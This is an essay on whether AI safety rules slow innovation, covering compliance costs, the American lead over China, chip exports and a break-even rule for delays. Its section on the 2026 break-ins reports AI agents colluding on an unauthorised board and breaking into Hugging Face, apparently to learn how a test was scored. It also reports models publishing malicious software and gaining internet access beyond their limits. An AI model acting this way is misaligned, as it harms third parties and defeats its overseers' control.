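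The industry group DIGITALEUROPE estimates the AI Act's total cost at about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. It also notes that the EU attracts only about 7.5% of global AI investment. But the Act's high-risk duties, which account for much of the expected cost, do not begin until December 2027. They could have discouraged investors in advance, but Europe was behind before anyone proposed them.

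The estimates for frontier models are much lower. In December 2023, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* estimated the cost of the strictest duties then under negotiation. The group assumed that five extra employees would spend at least three months testing each model, that an outside evaluator would test it twice because it failed the first time, and that the company would write documentation and set up a quality management system. The total was about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations, or 0.07% of the €2 billion the group expected a company to invest in building it. For a model trained with a hundredth as many operations, the cost was about €824,000, or 1.34% of the expected investment.

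The Future Society, an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules, counted the full price of the chips, although a company can use them for many models. This makes compliance look like a smaller share of the training cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the minimum in SB 1047, the same compliance work comes to about 1.5% of that amount. That is still small, and training has become more expensive since. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that training programmes for this year's frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, with one to three billion projected for late 2027.

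The true figure could be several times higher. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". It describes a test in which chatbots played compliance officers under a California rule on risk assessments. Two of them projected 400–580 hours in the first year, against an official estimate of 120. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, and even if The Future Society's figure were five times too low, the cost would be about €7 million, or 2–3% of a $300 million programme.

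None of these estimates includes the cost of waiting. A developer that finishes a model in March but must wait until June to release it loses three months of sales, which could easily exceed all the audit fees. Opponents of SB 1047 cited products that Meta and Apple had withheld or delayed in Europe as evidence of such losses, but both decisions came at least a year before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. They show that rules can delay products or keep them from consumers, but they are weak evidence of what a duty to test frontier models would do.

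### Distrust and slow adoption

Some rules might speed up the use of AI, since the White House's own action plan attributed slow adoption partly to distrust and a lack of clear governance. The remedies in AGORA's copy of the plan include sandboxes for trying out AI tools, but also national standards for AI in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture. The plan also calls for agencies to measure how much AI raises productivity in those fields, which is sensible because the government doesn't know how large a benefit overregulation would supposedly destroy.

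The passage on adoption gives no figures for how much of the delay comes from distrust and how much from regulation. The polls taken during the disputes over SB 1047 and Biden's order found large majorities in favour of testing AI, but someone who wants AI tested may still refuse to use it afterwards. INFORMS cites Pew surveys in which 91% of respondents thought they had lost control over how companies collect and use their personal information. That is strong evidence of distrust, but it concerns data, not AI, and dates from 2021 or earlier.

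The GDPR offers a rough test of whether rules build trust. If better privacy had reassured people, they should have used apps more. Janßen and colleagues estimated that total use would be 30.6% lower in the long run, because there would be fewer apps to choose from. The Oxford researchers noted that downloads rose by about 16% from the end of 2017 to the end of 2018, though they might have risen anyway. Neither figure isolates the effect of trust. Macron's claim that AI needs rules to spread is plausible for a hospital, which must answer to patients for a bad diagnosis, but less so for someone choosing a free chatbot.

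### How far ahead of China

The race argument depends on how much a rule slows American developers, whether China slows too, and how hard a lost lead is to regain.

The most recent estimate of the American lead is a judgement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, not a measurement. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing on 30 November 2026 that the leading American companies were usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeded six to twelve months. He was also announcing that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks, and a small lead made that delay look like a larger sacrifice.

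A one-time delay of six weeks uses up about a quarter of a six-month lead, or a ninth of a twelve-month lead. Repeated delays are more serious. As an invented example, suppose a rule adds a 60-day wait between model generations, and a company builds two generations a year and makes no progress while it waits. The company would lose four months a year, and a rival that did not wait would erase a lead of six to twelve months in one and a half to three years. Officials never presented this version of the race argument, which is the strongest.

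Amodei proposes something close to such a rule. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help build the next, and Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The real loss would be smaller than in the example, because people would keep working during the wait and Anthropic exempts safety research from its own wait. Amodei also makes the race argument, rejecting a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

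The state laws Trump wants to override impose no such wait. A developer can prepare most of the required paperwork while it trains and tests a model, so these laws should delay it little, if at all. Any effect on the lead would come from diverted staff or from investors who expect stricter laws to follow.

Development is speeding up for other reasons. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation. WPXI reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. If a rule slowed that pace by a tenth, Anthropic would still be moving about 80% faster than the year before. Faster progress also raises the stakes of the race, because a six-month lead now gives a country a larger advantage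 than it would have in 2024.

### China's own rules

China does restrain AI development. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithm with the authorities before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. Companies must also label AI-generated content and ensure that their systems' output reflects "core socialist values". These duties are binding, unlike the promises that American companies made to the White House.

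The main purpose of China's measures, however, is political control. They exempt research and any service that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could train a model that was good at designing viruses without having to submit it for testing under these rules. The measures may slow the release of Chinese chatbots without slowing the research behind them.

Bengio and his co-signatories were therefore right that China regulates AI more strictly than California would have, at least for public chatbots. This doesn't mean China would match an American rule on catastrophic risks, but it weakens the claim that countries lose the AI race if they require government checks before release. If Amodei's estimate is right, Chinese companies have stayed within about a year of the best American ones while working under such checks.

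It is less clear whether a lost lead is hard to regain. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be reproduced for less than ten million in 2026, so a determined state can always build last year's model. A country that fell behind because of a safety rule could therefore get within a year of the leaders cheaply, but overtaking them would cost much more. The paper lists power, capital and data, but not regulation, as the limits that are replacing chip supply.

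### Chip sales

The US government has more direct control over China's access to computing power than over how fast American companies develop AI. The action plan called for tighter export controls. But in December 2025, a few weeks after Trump warned that China would "easily catch us", his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers.

By May 2026 the administration had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips, none of which had shipped. An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the format commonly used for training. If all the approved chips were about that fast and ran together at full speed, they would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American frontier laws, in about 32 hours. At a more realistic third of full speed, they would need about four days. The chips would go to many buyers, who would use some of them to run existing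 models. Even so, the approved sales could give Chinese developers the means to train many frontier models, while SB 53 requires American developers to publish documents.

The usual defence of the sales is that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers and earn money that Nvidia can spend on better chips. That may be right, but it means letting China gain ground now in return for a longer-term American advantage. Officials rarely allowed for a similar trade-off when they discussed safety rules. Some members of Congress are making a new push to restrict China's access to Nvidia's chips, according to a headline carried with Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

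### The break-ins of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

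Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did, which undermines the assumption that a company will know when one of its models has escaped its control.

Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins ten days later. They involved three of its models and badly configured tests that went back to April. One model had published malicious software in a public library of Python code, and the software ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

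In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The break-ins fell far short of the mass casualties that SB 1047 and SB 53 describe, but they were close to the loss of control that the governments at Bletchley feared.

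### What delayed frontier work in 2026

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused much of its frontier training after the Hugging Face break-in and moved resources into safety. In September, another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The table also includes delays Anthropic chose for itself.

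| What the company delayed | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Anthropic's Mythos model | February to June | Anthropic's own decision to hold it back |
| OpenAI's training of its latest models for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A model's access to the internet |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release shelved | Tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
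| First stage of training for Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Higher standards for security and alignment, with no incident |

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives the length of the two-week pause, and *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), from the small outlet Radar Digital, gives the length of the 11-day pause. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) is the source for the cancelled release, and Tech Trenches is the source for the Mythos dates.

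Neither company publicly blamed a law for any of these delays. SB 53 had been in force since 1 January (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026), and the European Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August. Trump's June order gave the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release, but only if the developer agreed. On the public record, safety failures delayed OpenAI much more in 2026 than regulation did.

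But regulation could hardly have delayed anyone, because the American laws in force require almost no waiting. The comparison is good evidence that existing rules were not stifling the industry, though it shows little about what a stricter law would do. SB 1047's duty to secure a model before training might have delayed OpenAI less than two pauses and a cancelled release did. The duty might also have achieved nothing, since OpenAI evidently thought its tests were secure.

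Anthropic's delays support part of the race argument. The company chose to hold back Mythos, and Amodei wrote in October that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic also warned investors in its stock market prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It probably meant this, since a false statement to investors could bring a lawsuit. Caution slows frontier work whether or not a law requires it, but rivals benefit when only one company is cautious.

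The six-week delay may be smaller than it sounds. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. Anthropic also continued smaller research projects, which will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). But Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. These moves could slow the company for longer than the delay.

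Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but funds tracking a major share index had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

Safety failures also made regulation more likely, so a company that wants light regulation has a selfish reason to be careful. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into several AI companies, although its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had warned that companies might use safety fears to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)). OpenAI gave four outside evaluators deep access to its models and systems. Amodei called for laws that require testing by government agencies or evaluators they license, and that block models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities.

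### When a delay is worth its cost

The dispute between caution and speed can be written as a break-even rule. A delay is worth its cost if:

**reduction in the chance of disaster × loss from the disaster > benefits forgone during the delay**

As an invented example, suppose that a new generation of AI would bring benefits of $100 billion a year, and a testing rule delays it by three months, which costs $25 billion. Suppose also that a disaster would cost $2.5 trillion. If the tests lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point, they save $25 billion on average, so the rule breaks even. Lowering it by two points would save $50 billion, well above the cost of the delay, but lowering it by half a point would save only $12.5 billion.

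Changing the assumptions can reverse the answer. Existing models keep working during a delay, so a rule about new models postpones only the extra benefits of the new ones. If the new generation adds just $20 billion a year, a three-month delay costs $5 billion, and the tests are worth it if they lower the chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points. But if the delay pushes back a long period of growth in which the benefits reach $1 trillion a year and stay there, the total loss is three months at that higher level, or $250 billion before discounting future benefits. The tests would then have to lower the chance of disaster by ten percentage points.

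The race argument adds the cost of losing the lead to China. Suppose that the delay makes this two percentage points more likely, and that losing the lead would cost $1 trillion. That adds $20 billion to the original $25 billion, so the tests must now cut the risk by 1.8 percentage points to justify the delay. Trump's claim that China would "easily" catch up without one federal standard amounts to putting the probability close to 100%. The added cost would then be about $1 trillion, and the tests would have to cut the risk by about 41 points. The result depends heavily on Trump's prediction, for which he gave no evidence.

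The size of the disaster also matters. SB 1047 covered cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage. Preventing one $500 million attack with certainty would not justify a delay that costs $25 billion, so slowing the whole industry makes sense only if a much worse disaster is expected. A cheaper requirement, such as testing, is easier to justify. If testing a model costs $1.5 million, it pays for itself by lowering the chance of a $500 million attack by 0.3 percentage points.

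Money is a poor measure when the disaster is human extinction. *The AI Dilemma*, a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), models how much risk people should accept in exchange for growth. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to those who are already rich. If it loses value fast, even enormous growth doesn't justify much risk to everyone's life.

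Officials gave few of the numbers this calculation needs. The innovation chapter of the action plan doesn't estimate the dollar value of AI's benefits or of the losses from regulation. The $700 billion Vance cited is projected worldwide spending on AI in 2028, not the gain from it. Draghi's €750–800 billion is investment that Europe needs for many purposes besides AI. The $600 billion gain from overriding state laws is a trade group's estimate.

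Advocates of caution didn't give probabilities either. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "catastrophic" harm but didn't include an estimate of how likely it was. SB 1047 and SB 53 set the minimum damage that counts as a disaster, not the damage to expect. None of these texts includes a figure for how much a particular test or report would lower the risk, which may be impossible to measure. Delays are much easier to measure, because a government could ask each developer how many days a rule added to its last release.
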